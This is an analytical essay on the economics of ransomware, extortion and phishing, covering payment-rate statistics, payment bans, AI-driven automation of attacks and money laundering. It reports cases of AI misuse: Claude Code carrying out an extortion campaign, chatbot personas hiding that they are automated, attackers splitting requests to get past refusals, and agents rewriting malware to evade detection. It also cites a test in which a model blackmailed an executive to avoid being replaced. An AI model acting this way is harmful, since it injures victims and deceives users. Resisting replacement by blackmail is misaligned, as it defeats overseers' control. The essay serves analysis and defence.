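At the start of 2019, 85% of Coveware's clients paid, and the average ransom was only $12,762. The share that paid averaged 77% over the whole of 2019, 49% in 2021 and 24% in 2025. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) puts it at 19% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest on record. Coveware reports that it rose slightly in the third quarter, to just over 20%.

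The amounts in the table come from Coveware's quarterly figures, including the third-quarter 2025 figures reported in TechRadar's *The end of ransomware?*. The last column is the share of clients who paid multiplied by the mean payment.

| Quarter | Clients who paid | Median payment | Mean payment | Criminals' revenue per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 23% | $140,000 | $377,000 | $87,000 |
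| Q4 2025 | 20% | $325,000 | $592,000 | $118,000 |
| Q1 2026 | 23% | $301,000 | $680,000 | $156,000 |
| Q2 2026 | 19% | $150,000 | $1,881,000 | $357,000 |
| Q3 2026 | just over 20% | $400,000 | $1,025,000 | about $210,000 |

Criminals made the most money per case in the quarter with the lowest payment rate. They made an estimated $11,000 per case in early 2019 and about eight times as much in the third quarter of 2025. Coveware's clients are now far less likely to pay, but attackers go after larger organizations and ask for more, so a falling payment rate doesn't mean extortion has become less profitable.

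Quarterly changes are weak evidence of a trend. If the 19% payment rate is based on about 99 cases, as Coveware's other figures imply, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 28%, which includes every other rate in the table. Median payments are just as unstable. Coveware's *Patch Management Goes from Hard to Ludicrous in the Agentic AI Era* (2026) attributed a 7% fall in the median to better backups and firmer refusals at smaller companies, but the median then halved, and a quarter later it rose by 167%.

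When attackers only stole data, 19% of Coveware's clients paid in the third quarter of 2025, according to Help Net Security, and 15% did in the second quarter of 2026. Veeam puts the rate at 25% for the last quarter of 2025, above the 20% for all cases. Data theft alone therefore usually gives attackers less leverage than encryption, but the difference is small and doesn't appear in every quarter.

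### Why other sources give different rates

Other sources put the share of victims who pay at anywhere from 21% to 48%, mainly because they count different victims.

| Source | Victims counted | Share who paid | Typical payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint, Q3 2026 | 29 clients in negotiations | 21% | $321,000 (mean) |
| Coveware, 2025 | Clients | 24% | $140,000 to $325,000 (quarterly medians, second half) |
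| Chainalysis, 2025 | Victims of ransomware groups worldwide | 28% | nearly $60,000 (median) |
| Verizon, 2026 report | Ransomware cases from its contributors | 31% | $139,875 (median) |
| Sophos, 2026 survey | Organizations with encrypted data | 48% | $769,000 (median) |

Sophos has the highest rate because it leaves out organizations that stopped the attack before their data was encrypted. Attackers encrypted data at 56% of the organizations in its survey, and 48% of those paid to recover it, so about 27% of all those attacked paid to recover data. That is close to the other rates, but partly by coincidence. Coveware's rate also leaves out most companies that stop an attack early, because they seldom need to hire a negotiator.

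Sophos also surveyed only organizations with 100 to 5,000 employees, while 23% of Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026 involved smaller ones. This difference affects the amounts paid more than the payment rates. In the survey, the median payment was $50,000 for organizations with less than $50 million in revenue and $5.7 million for those with more than $5 billion. 2% of respondents reported extortion without encryption. Companies that suffered only data theft may not think of it as ransomware, which would keep many of them out of the survey.

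GuidePoint is a security company that negotiates for victims. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the share of its clients who paid fell from 50% (nine of 18) to just under 21% (six of 29) in a year. These are too few cases to show much about trends. Many of the clients had insurance, and GuidePoint says its cases are more severe than average.

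Chainalysis traces cryptocurrency payments on public ledgers, so it can detect payments by victims who never hired anyone or told the police, but only if it knows that the receiving address belongs to criminals. According to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*, Chainalysis's payment rate fell from 63.8% in 2024 to 28.8% in 2025. Coveware's rate fell only from 30% to 24%. This large difference suggests that part of Chainalysis's drop comes from how it calculates the rate.

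### More attacks, about the same money

According to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*, Chainalysis also estimates that criminals received about $820 million in total in 2025, while the number of attacks they claimed rose by 50%. This comparison is the closest thing to a natural test of whether more attacks bring in more money.

Comparisons of yearly ransomware payments depend on which estimates we use, because Chainalysis keeps finding more payments after it publishes a total. It first estimated 2024 payments at $813 million, later raised that to $892 million, and expects the 2025 total to reach about $900 million. It also raised its 2022 total by 24%, according to ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*.

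| 2025 estimate | 2024 estimate | Change in revenue | Change in revenue per claimed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| $820 million (first) | $813 million (first) | +1% | −33% |
| $820 million (first) | $892 million (revised) | −8% | −39% |
| $900 million (expected) | $892 million (revised) | +1% | −33% |
| $1,017 million (if raised by 24%) | $892 million (revised) | +14% | −24% |

Comparing the two first estimates is the fairest comparison available, and it shows that revenue per claimed attack fell by a third. It would be unchanged only if the 2025 total eventually reached $1.34 billion. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* notes that even $900 million would be below the totals for 2020 and 2021.

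Counts of claimed attacks are less reliable than figures for money paid, because criminals exaggerate, recycle or invent some of the victims they list. Comparitech's *Ransomware roundup* (2026) counted 353 claims by the group Qilin in the first quarter of 2026, of which 23 were confirmed. Many of the others may be genuine, since victims often say nothing. But if the share of false claims grew in 2025, real attacks rose by less than 50%.

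Refusals can also increase the number of claims, because criminals mostly name victims who haven't paid. A speaker in SANS Institute's *Are Ransomware Victims Paying Less?* suggested that more names may simply mean fewer payments. With Coveware's rates, the share of victims who refused to pay rose from 70% in 2024 to 76% in 2025. That alone would raise the number of claims by about 9%, leaving attacks up about 38% and revenue per attack down about 27%. With Chainalysis's rates, the share refusing nearly doubled, from 36% to 71%, which would explain the whole increase in claims without any additional attacks. Coveware's steadier series seems the better guide, but the test is weaker than the headline numbers make it look.

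It also wasn't a controlled experiment. Attackers may have launched more attacks because each one was bringing in less. *Computing* reports that they were also turning to smaller companies, which can't pay as much.

Other data also suggest that revenue grows more slowly than the number of attacks. The cyber insurer Cowbell saw 45% more ransomware attacks in 2025, but its average ransom payment was about 44% lower than in 2022 (Insurance Journal, 2026). GuidePoint's clients together paid about $2.2 million in the third quarter of 2025 and $1.9 million a year later, although GuidePoint handled 61% more cases. The number of claimed victims has kept rising. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a record 2,830 for the third quarter of 2026.

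A second test comes from CL0P, a group that has repeatedly found a flaw in one widely used program and stolen data from everyone who ran it. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates what share of the victims paid, judging from its own cases:

| Program attacked | Year | Organizations affected | Share who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion | 2021 | over 100 | about 25% |
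| GoAnywhere | 2023 | 100 to 150 | about 20% |
| MOVEit | 2023 | 2,000 to 3,000 | about 2.5% |
| Cleo | 2024 | several hundred | none in Coveware's cases |

These rates imply 20 to 30 paying victims for GoAnywhere and 50 to 75 for MOVEit a few months later. MOVEit had roughly 20 times as many victims but only two or three times as many payments. Some of those victims were affected only indirectly and may never have received a demand. Coveware says thefts from customers of Snowflake and of services for managing customer records also led to few payments. It largely attributes these thefts to ShinyHunters.

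All these totals probably miss some payments. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury office that collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions, counted about $1.1 billion in ransomware payments for 2023. Chainalysis also estimated $1.1 billion that year, but for the entire world. Unless the bank reports overstate the payments, Chainalysis must have missed most payments outside the United States or many inside it. The undercount matters less for the trend, as long as Chainalysis misses a similar share each year.

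### A few very large payments

In the second quarter of 2026, the median payment by Coveware's clients was $150,000 and the mean was $1.88 million. If 19 clients paid, they paid about $35.7 million in total. The ten smallest payments were each $150,000 or less, so they added up to at most $1.5 million. The other nine must have averaged at least $3.8 million and made up more than 95% of the money.

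Coveware attributes the high mean largely to Silent Ransom's campaign against law firms. The group steals clients' confidential files without encrypting anything. Thousands of its internal messages, published in early October 2026, show how it negotiated. *Leaked chats show Russian extortion gang sending ‘agents’ into US law firms* (Martin, 2026) describes records laid out like a salesperson's, in which victims moved from "chat" to "offer" to "contract" to "gold". In one negotiation, the figures rose in steps from $100,000 to $6 million.

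The Silent Ransom Group's leaked records list about 50 organizations. *Silent Ransom Group Allegedly Extorted $207 Million Without Encrypting Files* (Paganini, 2026) reports an alleged total of $207 million from 27 law firms in six months, or about $7.7 million each. That total would be a quarter of what Chainalysis traced to all ransomware groups in 2025. The figures come from the criminals themselves, whose messages also contain boasts and fantasies. Chainalysis linked some of the cryptocurrency addresses in the leak to known extortions by the group but said it couldn't vouch for all the claims.

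If 27 of about 50 victims paid, the rate was 54%, more than three times the 15% that Coveware recorded for data theft in the second quarter. The comparison overstates the group's success, because its records cover only victims who had begun to talk, and many companies never answer a ransom note. Still, we can't predict what a law firm would do from a payment rate measured mostly on other kinds of victims.

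### Why most victims refuse

What a victim gains by paying for silence depends on how much the payment lowers the chance of publication. If publication would cost the victim D, and its probability is p₀ after a refusal and p₁ after a payment, the most that a payment is worth is

D × (p₀ − p₁)

Suppose publication would cost a company $5 million and is 80% likely if the company refuses to pay. If the company believes paying would lower the chance to 20%, it makes sense to pay up to $3 million. If it expects a 60% chance of publication even after paying, the limit is $1 million.

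The best evidence that p₁ is high comes from LockBit, a ransomware group that attacked about 7,000 victims in two years. Advisers had told victims that LockBit would probably delete stolen data after a payment, because a group known for breaking its word would earn less in future. When police seized LockBit's systems in February 2024, they found that the group hadn't deliberately deleted any data since 2022, despite repeated payments. Victims couldn't have known this before the seizure, so LockBit could break its promises without losing future payments.

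After the June 2026 theft, Klue said it was in contact with a group called Icarus, which had said it was taking steps to delete the data. Coveware reports that someone purportedly paid a ransom. Within days, Klue's customers learned that another criminal group had samples of the data and the victims' names, and was demanding money too. Icarus may itself have been robbed, so even criminals who intend to delete stolen data may be unable to ensure that no copies remain.

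Some of the damage also happens whether or not the victim pays. A company may still have to notify regulators and customers about the theft, and customers can still sue. D, the cost that the criminals' silence could prevent, is therefore smaller than the total cost of the theft. Negotiating is also risky, because some criminals harass executives once a company replies, for example by swatting them.

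CL0P's theft of data from users of Oracle's business software in 2025 suggests that the reasoning against paying for silence has spread. Much of the data was sensitive, and victims generally couldn't work out what CL0P had taken, which should have made them more willing to pay. Coveware still recorded one of the lowest levels of payment and contact of any CL0P campaign. But Coveware advises against such payments, so its clients may refuse more often than other victims.

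### Bans on paying

Even when paying is the best choice for one victim, it gives criminals money and a reason to attack others. Supporters of payment bans want to remove that reason. A ban also strengthens the victim's bargaining position, because an attacker has less to gain from attacking a hospital or city that it knows can't legally pay.

Laws adopted by 2025 restricted extortion payments but did not ban them for everyone. Since 2021, North Carolina has barred state agencies and local governments from paying, and Florida has done the same since 2022. In July 2025 the British government announced plans to ban payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, and to make other businesses notify it before they pay. Since May 2025, Australia has required businesses with annual revenue above A$3 million to report payments within 72 hours. In the United States, anyone who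 pays a group under government sanctions risks a civil penalty, even if they did not know who the group was.

Bans on ransom payments by public bodies target frequent payers. In Sophos' survey, 72% of state and local governments with encrypted data paid, the highest share of any sector, compared with 32% of retailers. Such a ban would hurt because governments may be paying to restore services that residents depend on, and they would still lack backups.

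Hospitals are the hardest case for a ban on ransom payments. Veeam cites research that found death rates 35% to 41% higher when ransomware hit hospitals. A ban with no exceptions could lead to deaths before it discouraged any attacks, but if hospitals were exempt, attackers would know that hospitals could still pay.

Companies may also break the law and pay secretly. A company facing bankruptcy may prefer the risk of a fine. After paying, it can't ask the police for help, and the criminals could threaten to reveal the payment as well. Secret payments would also make ransom statistics even less reliable.

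A ban on extortion payments would need high, though not perfect, compliance to work. Attacks are profitable as long as the payment rate exceeds the cost of an attack divided by the mean payment. If an attack costs $20,000 (an invented figure) and the mean payment is $1 million, attackers break even at a payment rate of 2%. Starting from Coveware's 20% payment rate, a ban would have to prevent nine in ten payments to stop the average attack from making a profit. Groups that target the richest victims could profit at even lower payment rates.

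Mandatory reporting would be less risky for victims than a payment ban and would show how much they really pay. Governments could help hospitals and small cities test their backups before banning them from paying. That would reduce payments for locked files without leaving anyone unable to recover, though it would do nothing about stolen data.

### More credible or more selective extortionists

The formula for the value of silence implies that extortionists could get paid more often than they do today by convincing victims that payment works, which lowers p₁, or by choosing victims with more to lose, which raises D.

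Extortionists find it hard to convince victims that paying will keep stolen data secret. In the example above, an extortionist whom the victim fully trusted could ask for up to $4 million instead of $1 million. But files are easy to copy, and any of the several people usually involved in an attack might keep a copy. The leak of Silent Ransom's messages also named several victims who had paid to keep their cases secret. Even a skilled negotiator cannot prove that every copy is gone, which should limit what extortionists can demand, provided that victims remember this under pressure.

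Encryption makes a criminal's offer more credible, because victims can test the key. Coveware expects some groups to return to encryption for this reason. In Sophos' survey, the share of attacks that succeeded in encrypting data had already risen from 50% to 56% in a year. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) reports that Akira, which attacks many midsized companies and encrypts their files, asks for less than most groups but gets paid more often than average. Victims' ability to refuse such groups depends more on working backups than on knowing how criminals behave.

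Extortionists seem to gain more by choosing victims with more to lose than by earning victims' trust. One law firm told Silent Ransom that LockBit had kept data it promised to delete, and asked for proof that every copy would be destroyed. Its executives had still authorized $1 million. A firm can reasonably pay even if it doubts the criminals' promise. If the release of its clients' secrets would cost it $50 million, lowering the risk by 20 percentage points is worth $10 million.

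Silent Ransom's members also discussed photographing a target's child and kidnapping executives, but the messages don't show that they did either. Threats of violence could make a victim pay even when the stolen files are worth little. Backups would not help a victim resist such threats, nor would knowing from experience that extortionists make false promises.

But few of the companies that attackers can reach by email have this much to lose. If each of the 100 largest US law firms paid once at the average that Silent Ransom claimed, the total would be about $770 million, nearly as much as Chainalysis traced worldwide in 2025. After that, the group would have to return to the same firms or target less valuable ones. Its attacks also took a lot of work. It recruited people to enter offices in person, and its apparent leader estimated that only one recruit in ten was usable.

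## What automation makes cheaper, and what stays scarce

Attacks that take as much work as Silent Ransom's are worthwhile only against victims who can pay a lot. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Herley argued that anyone who puts effort into each target needs victims of above-average value and must be able to identify them. If software does more of the work, less valuable victims become worth attacking too. How many more depends on which of the attacker's tasks become easier and what then limits the number of attacks.

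### Why attackers leave most people alone

Most internet users come to no harm in a given year, even though many take few precautions. Florêncio and Herley explain this in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) by pointing out that an attacker who targets millions of people has to profit on average, not just in particular cases. A dog's name may occasionally get an attacker into its owner's bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names would cost far more than the names are worth.

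Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of bringing in $50, or 50 cents on average. If each target takes $10 of labor, the attacker loses an average of $9.50 per target. If software cuts that cost to 10 cents, the attacker gains an average of 40 cents per target and can profit by attacking everyone.

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, gives the general condition. If d is the share of people who would yield a profit when attacked, G the net gain from each of them and C the cost of an attack, attacking everyone pays when

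d > C / (G + C)

If 1% of people would yield a profit, an attacker who targets everyone makes money only when the net gain from each success is more than 99 times the cost of each attempt. In the $50 example, cutting the cost per attempt from $10 to 10 cents lowers the share of people who must yield a profit from 20% to 0.2%.

Attackers can also pick out the people who look most promising, for example by their job or address. In one version of Herley's model, the attacker gives everyone a score, and a profitable target scores higher than an unprofitable one 90% of the time. Applying that version to the $50 example, with a million people of whom 10,000 would pay, gives these results for an attacker who maximizes profit:

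| Cost per target | People attacked | People who pay | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 5,600 | 1,900 | $41,000 |
| $0.10 | 499,000 | 9,600 | $432,000 |

Even at $10 per target, the attack is profitable if the attacker targets only the most promising 0.6% of people. If the cost falls a hundredfold, the attacker targets about 90 times as many people, but the number who pay rises only fivefold because the attacker was already reaching the victims who were easiest to find. Attacks can therefore increase much more than losses do.

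The model assumes that the attacker already knows how to score people. Herley doubts this is realistic when victims are rare, because an attacker needs many examples of victims to learn what they have in common. Looking for them can also use up the attacker's money. If one attack in 1,000 succeeds and each costs $20, an attacker with $10,000 has a 60% chance of running out before the first success. At 10 cents per attack, the same money pays for 100,000 attempts, so the attacker can also afford to learn whom to attack.

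Differences between victims also used to protect them. In one of Herley's examples, when potential victims are divided among 20 weaknesses that each need a separate attack, the number of actual victims falls by a factor of 17. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that language models weaken this protection. Attackers have had to choose between reaching many people with one generic attack and tailoring an attack to a few, but a model can adapt an attack to each victim with little human work.

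### The cost of a conversation

Many scam emails promise a share of a fortune stuck in Nigeria, although the story has become a joke. In an online catalog of such emails that Herley examined, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named other West African countries. Herley's explanation is that sending the email costs almost nothing, but answering replies takes a lot of work. An absurd story puts off the many people who would reply to a plausible one but become suspicious before they pay, which leaves the scammer with the most gullible.

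Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on which emails succeed. Beginners with few resources might be copying an old format, while a smaller number of more plausible emails might make most of the money.

If Herley is right, scams should become more believable once software can handle the replies, because scammers would then lose little by talking to people who never pay. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers evidence that software can do this at scale. It describes a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 invented personas run by Claude talked to at least 25,000 people, who paid to keep chatting. The personas had instructions never to reveal that they were automated.

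Claude handled about 2.36 million messages in that time, or roughly 94 for each person. At one message a minute, human workers would have needed a full-time staff of about 490 to do the same work. The studio still needed real people to make live video calls and follow users on social media, which helped convince users that the apps were genuine. Its feed included about one real person for every three automated personas.

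Other scammers have automated less. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Intelligence Report Identifies New Tactics in AI-Enhanced Scams* quotes OpenAI on a fake dating agency in Cambodia that combined an automated chatbot with staff who typed requests into ChatGPT by hand, which OpenAI called unusual. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) covers another Cambodian network, which used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling scams and to impersonate police. Bîzgă (2026) reports in *OpenAI shuts down ChatGPT accounts used by organized scam networks* that the investigation also found signs of human trafficking and forced labor in some of the compounds. Scammers who force people to work save less money by replacing them with software.

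Scammers who automate their conversations still have to find people to talk to. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam that seems to have drawn in many of its targets through targeted advertisements on social media. Advertisements cost money, and a platform can refuse them or close the scammer's account.

### Which tasks software has taken over

Research and writing were the easiest tasks to automate. Czybik and colleagues measured a cost of three cents per person, so looking up a million people and writing to each would cost about $30,000. The search would find some people's jobs and colleagues, but usually not details like a dog's name.

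Telephone calls are also cheap to automate. The system that Figueiredo and colleagues tested in 2024 cost about a dollar or less per successful call. Evidence from the dating apps suggests that live video was harder to automate in early 2026, at least for a business that wanted to hold thousands of conversations at once.

Software can also do much of the work of a break-in. Anthropic describes several criminals it suspects of working with ShinyHunters. One downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. Another broke into a software company and used AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, to copy more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 organizations. The copying took about 34 hours, and the agents did nearly all the work.

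The time needed to read thousands of mailboxes used to limit what criminals could do with stolen data. Carlini and colleagues tested language models on half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. A conventional search tool found just over 300 passwords, and about 30% of its results were wrong. A language model found more than 600, with fewer than 5% wrong.

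The language model also found an executive's affair with another employee without human help. This supports the earlier suggestion that software could search stolen mail for blackmail material. Processing all the emails cost $60 to $100, or about 40 to 67 cents per employee, compared with $1.50 in total for the conventional tool. Carlini and colleagues judged some of their attacks too expensive for wide use in 2025 but expected prices to keep falling. By then, a small model already outperformed the original GPT-4 at a hundredth of its launch price.

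### An extortion campaign run with Claude

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs, in a campaign that may have affected at least 17 organizations within a month, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. Claude scanned for weak points, collected passwords and copied files. It then analyzed the victims' finances to suggest how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes that cited each victim's figures and the regulations it might have broken. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in bitcoin.

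Claude also drew up alternatives in case a victim refused to pay, such as selling the data or extorting individual donors whose details were in the files. This could make each break-in more valuable, since the criminal can try several ways to make money from the same files with little extra work.

However, if these 17 victims paid as often as Coveware's clients did in data thefts (15% to 25% of the time), only three or four would have paid. A well-written note might raise that rate a little. Anthropic concluded a year later that AI lowers attackers' costs but leaves the potential payoffs largely unchanged. In the cases it had seen, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them.

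Models sometimes make threats without being told to. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models that managed email at fictional companies. In one test, the emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of trials. Because the executive was fictional, the experiment did not measure how often people give in to such threats.

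The work that people still have to do sets a lower limit on an attacker's costs. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a research prototype that uses a language model to plan and carry out a ransomware attack for about 70 cents per run. The prototype's developers expect such software to make small victims profitable. But the 70 cents doesn't cover negotiating with the victim or collecting the ransom. If people still have to do those tasks, and they make up a tenth of the cost of an attack, automating everything else can cut the total cost at most tenfold.

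### How criminals use AI in general

AI companies' case studies are a biased sample, because each company sees only how people use its own models, and Anthropic says it picked its most notable cases rather than typical ones. Broader counts show more routine use. Verizon found that the median attacker researched or used AI help for 15 documented techniques, and some did so for 40 or 50. Most of the malware they built with this help did familiar things. In the median case, 55 known programs already did the same, and less than 2.5% of observations involved a technique with at most one known example.

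*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports a similar median of 16 techniques among 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. This doesn't independently confirm Verizon's figure, because Verizon's report includes some of Anthropic's results. Among the banned users, 69% used Claude to help develop tools such as malicious software, but only 6.5% used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network.

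How attackers use Claude may be changing. Between the first and second halves of the year, its use for phishing fell by 8.6%, while its use for finding accounts inside a victim's systems rose by 8.9%. The share of users whom Anthropic rated as at least a medium risk rose from 33% to 56%, though Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of this rise.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also found that the groups it banned mostly added AI to their existing methods instead of building new ones around it. Cheaper versions of familiar attacks are still a serious problem, but defenses that stopped those attacks should mostly keep working. The main exceptions are defenses that relied on attackers' lack of time.

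### Receiving and laundering the money

Stolen money has to reach the criminals in a form that nobody can take back. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves often send the money through a money mule. The mule receives the transfer, sometimes without knowing the money is stolen, and passes it on by a method that banks can't reverse.

Herley argues in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* (2014) that the supply of money mules limits theft from bank accounts more than the supply of passwords does. A mule can receive money only once or twice before banks start reversing the transfers. According to anecdotal reports, stolen bank logins sold for a fraction of a cent per dollar in the account. This fits Herley's explanation, because criminals would pay more if they could easily empty the account.

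If each money mule can move $10,000 (an invented figure), a gang with 1,000 mules can launder at most $10 million, no matter how many passwords it steals. Stealing $1 billion would take 100,000 mules. Perfect persuasion would make mules easier to recruit, but it would not directly remove this limit, which depends on the number of accounts and not the number of victims.

Criminals seem to have enough bank accounts to receive very large sums. Victims of business email compromise, who usually pay by bank transfer, reported losing $3.05 billion in 2025. Banks froze at most 22% of that at the FBI's request, though they may have stopped more on their own.

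Cryptocurrency is a stronger objection to the idea that mules limit theft. A company that pays a ransom in bitcoin sends it directly to the extortionist, and no bank can reverse the payment. Ransomware groups received about $820 million this way in 2025, by Chainalysis's first estimate, without needing a mule for each victim.

Criminals who extort bitcoin eventually need to turn most of it into something they can spend. Because bitcoin payments are traceable, an exchange that trades cryptocurrency for ordinary money can recognize coins from a known extortion and freeze them. The bottleneck therefore moves from the bank to the exchange, where criminals need accounts that appear to belong to someone else.

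Software can also help criminals obtain verified accounts. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who used bots to open accounts at exchanges and online marketplaces, got them through the identity checks and saved them for later. The criminal also led people through genuine identity checks on imitation sites and captured the verified sessions. It is unclear how many such accounts would stay open once large sums passed through them.

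Some scams hardly need laundering. The dating apps sold virtual coins, so the money arrived as thousands of small, ordinary-looking purchases. The studio depended on app stores and payment companies instead of money mules, and it designed the apps to hide some features when the stores reviewed them. A store could have cut off much of the income by removing the apps.

Laundering limits an attacker's income only if usable accounts run short. A launderer's fee alone has little effect. In the $50 example, a 30% fee would leave the attacker $35 per victim, so at 10 cents per target the attack would break even if one target in 350 fell victim, instead of one in 500. Controls on mule accounts and exchanges should therefore aim to reduce the number of usable accounts, not just make each one more expensive.

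### Automation on the defenders' side

Defenders can automate their work too, and large ones have to. Microsoft analyzes 31 million possible signs of account compromise a day. Reviewing them by hand at one minute each would take about 65,000 people, nearly twice the 35,000 full-time security engineers Microsoft employs. Microsoft also blocks about 4.7 million new malicious files a day. These figures measure how much work the software does, but not how many attacks it misses.

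Attackers can use AI to evade this kind of detection. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malicious software. If the products did, the agents rewrote the software until they no longer did, then made it available for new attacks. Defenders used to gain time whenever they identified a tool, because the attackers had to build another by hand. The group was after military and diplomatic secrets, but criminals could use the same method.

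Rewriting their software doesn't help attackers get past a passkey, a limit on exports or a fixed list of receiving accounts, because those controls don't depend on recognizing the attack or responding quickly. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the attackers went from one stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours, so a security team that reviewed alerts the next morning would have been too late. Security software can cut off a suspicious session within seconds, but it will sometimes lock out a real employee.

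AI companies can also ban attackers' accounts or refuse to help them. One Iranian group asked Claude directly for help with obviously malicious tasks, and Claude refused nine times out of ten. Its safeguards were less consistent when the group split the work into small, harmless-looking requests.

Bans do little to stop attackers who can easily get access again. The dating studio used resellers that supplied a stream of new accounts, and a French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on AI access keys stolen from other customers. Attackers who use stolen keys also don't pay for the AI. Others can run openly available models on their own computers, as Czybik and colleagues did, so no company can ban them.

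Defenders can also waste attackers' effort. Herley suggests replying to scam emails without paying, and setting up fake bank accounts that look worth robbing, because both add unprofitable targets. Automated conversation makes this less effective, since a scammer's software can talk to a decoy for a few cents. Decoys could still be useful if they reached the steps that depend on scarce resources. A decoy that got a scammer to schedule a live video call would take up a paid worker's time, and one that obtained a mule's account number could let the bank close the account before a real victim sent any money.

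## A combined estimate of the global yield

Multiplying the rates measured at each step gives a rough estimate of how many accounts a phishing campaign breaks into. The table starts from a million delivered messages, each sent to a different person. It combines the click rates from Braunschweig, the share of phishing-page visitors who later suffered fraud, and the exposure that remains after login defenses.

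| Case | Click rate | Visitors who give up a credential | Credentials | Exposure | Accounts opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic messages, 2022 attackers | 3.9% | 7.42% | 2,900 | 30.5% | 880 |
| Personalized messages, 2022 attackers | 10% | 7.42% | 7,400 | 30.5% | 2,270 |
| Generic messages, attackers relay codes | 3.9% | 7.42% | 2,900 | 86% | 2,500 |
| Personalized messages, attackers relay codes | 10% | 7.42% | 7,400 | 86% | 6,400 |
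| Perfect persuasion, today's phishing-resistant coverage | 100% | 100% | 1,000,000 | 86% | 860,000 |
| Perfect persuasion, 99% coverage | 100% | 100% | 1,000,000 | 1.1% | 11,000 |

The first two rows assume that MFA of any kind works as well as it did in 2022, when few attackers relayed codes. The next two count only phishing-resistant login as a defense. These two rows are the better guide to a phishing campaign, because a phisher can easily relay codes.

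The last row assumes that 99% of accounts accept only phishing-resistant login and that it stops 99.9% of attacks on them. Of the 11,000 accounts opened, 10,000 are among the 1% without that protection, and about 1,000 have protection that fails. The total is still higher than the 6,400 accounts opened with personalized messages today, because perfect persuasion would multiply that number by 135 and near-universal coverage would cut the result by a factor of only 78.

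The last row also assumes that account recovery is as strong as the login. If an impostor could talk a help desk into resetting 5% of the protected accounts, the attacker would get into about 60,000 accounts instead of 11,000.

### Which inputs move the answer most

Nobody has measured all these rates in one group of people. The click rates come from staff at a German university and the fraud rate from customers of a financial company in 2018 and 2019. Meyer and colleagues measured the effectiveness of MFA on work accounts in 2022, and Liu measured its coverage among Okta's customers in January 2025.

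The 7.42% figure is the least reliable input. Oest and colleagues call it a lower bound because it leaves out fraud against visitors they couldn't identify. It also counts accounts that criminals had managed to get into, so it already reflects whatever login protection those customers had. Applying the exposure rate afterwards counts some of that protection twice, which makes the estimates too low.

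The personalized estimate could also be too high. The phishing pages in that study imitated a financial company, so people who clicked probably expected to log in. Someone who clicks on a conference invitation out of curiosity may leave when the page asks for a password. The risk of fraud also varied widely among visitors. Those who loaded more pages than average and then returned to the company's real site were ten times as likely to suffer a fraudulent withdrawal.

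The table's range can be roughly checked against earlier research cited by Oest and colleagues, which found that 5% to 8% of people click on mass phishing messages and about 9% hand over credentials. If the 9% refers to people who clicked, a million messages would yield 4,500 to 7,200 credentials, which is within the range.

The estimate is a product of rates, so a 10% error in any one of them changes the result by 10%. The inputs with the widest range of plausible values therefore matter most. The next table varies one input at a time, starting from the estimate that personalized messages and relays compromise 6,400 accounts.

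| Input | Low value | High value | Accounts opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click rate | 1.4% (typical company exercise) | 54% (volunteers in a small experiment) | 890 to 34,500 |
| Visitors who give up a credential | 2.35% (online shoppers who buy) | 50% (assumed) | 2,000 to 43,000 |
| Exposure after login defenses | 30.5% (2022 attackers) | 93% (half of protected users can also use a code) | 2,270 to 6,900 |

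The click rate affects the estimate most, changing it by a factor of 39. The step after the click changes it by a factor of 21, but only because both ends of that range are guesses. A trial that recorded how many employees typed a password, not just how many clicked, would narrow the estimate considerably. Uncertainty about the current coverage of login defenses changes the estimate only threefold, but coverage is the input that employers can change most. Raising it to 99% would cut the 6,400 accounts to about 80.

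All these figures are per million messages delivered. If filters let through only one message in ten, an attacker would have to send ten million to get the same result.

### Messages and people

The yield grows in proportion to the number of messages only while there are new people to write to. For repeated messages to the same people, the earlier formula for the chance of at least one click gives the right answer if *p* is changed to the chance that one personalized message yields a credential, 0.742%. Multiplying 6,400 accounts by 365 would give 2.3 million accounts for a year of daily messages to a million people, more than those people have if each has one.

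| Personalized messages to each person in a year | People who give up a credential | Accounts opened per million people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 6,400 |
| 12 | 8.5% | 74,000 |
| 52 | 32% | 276,000 |
| 365 | 93% | 803,000 |

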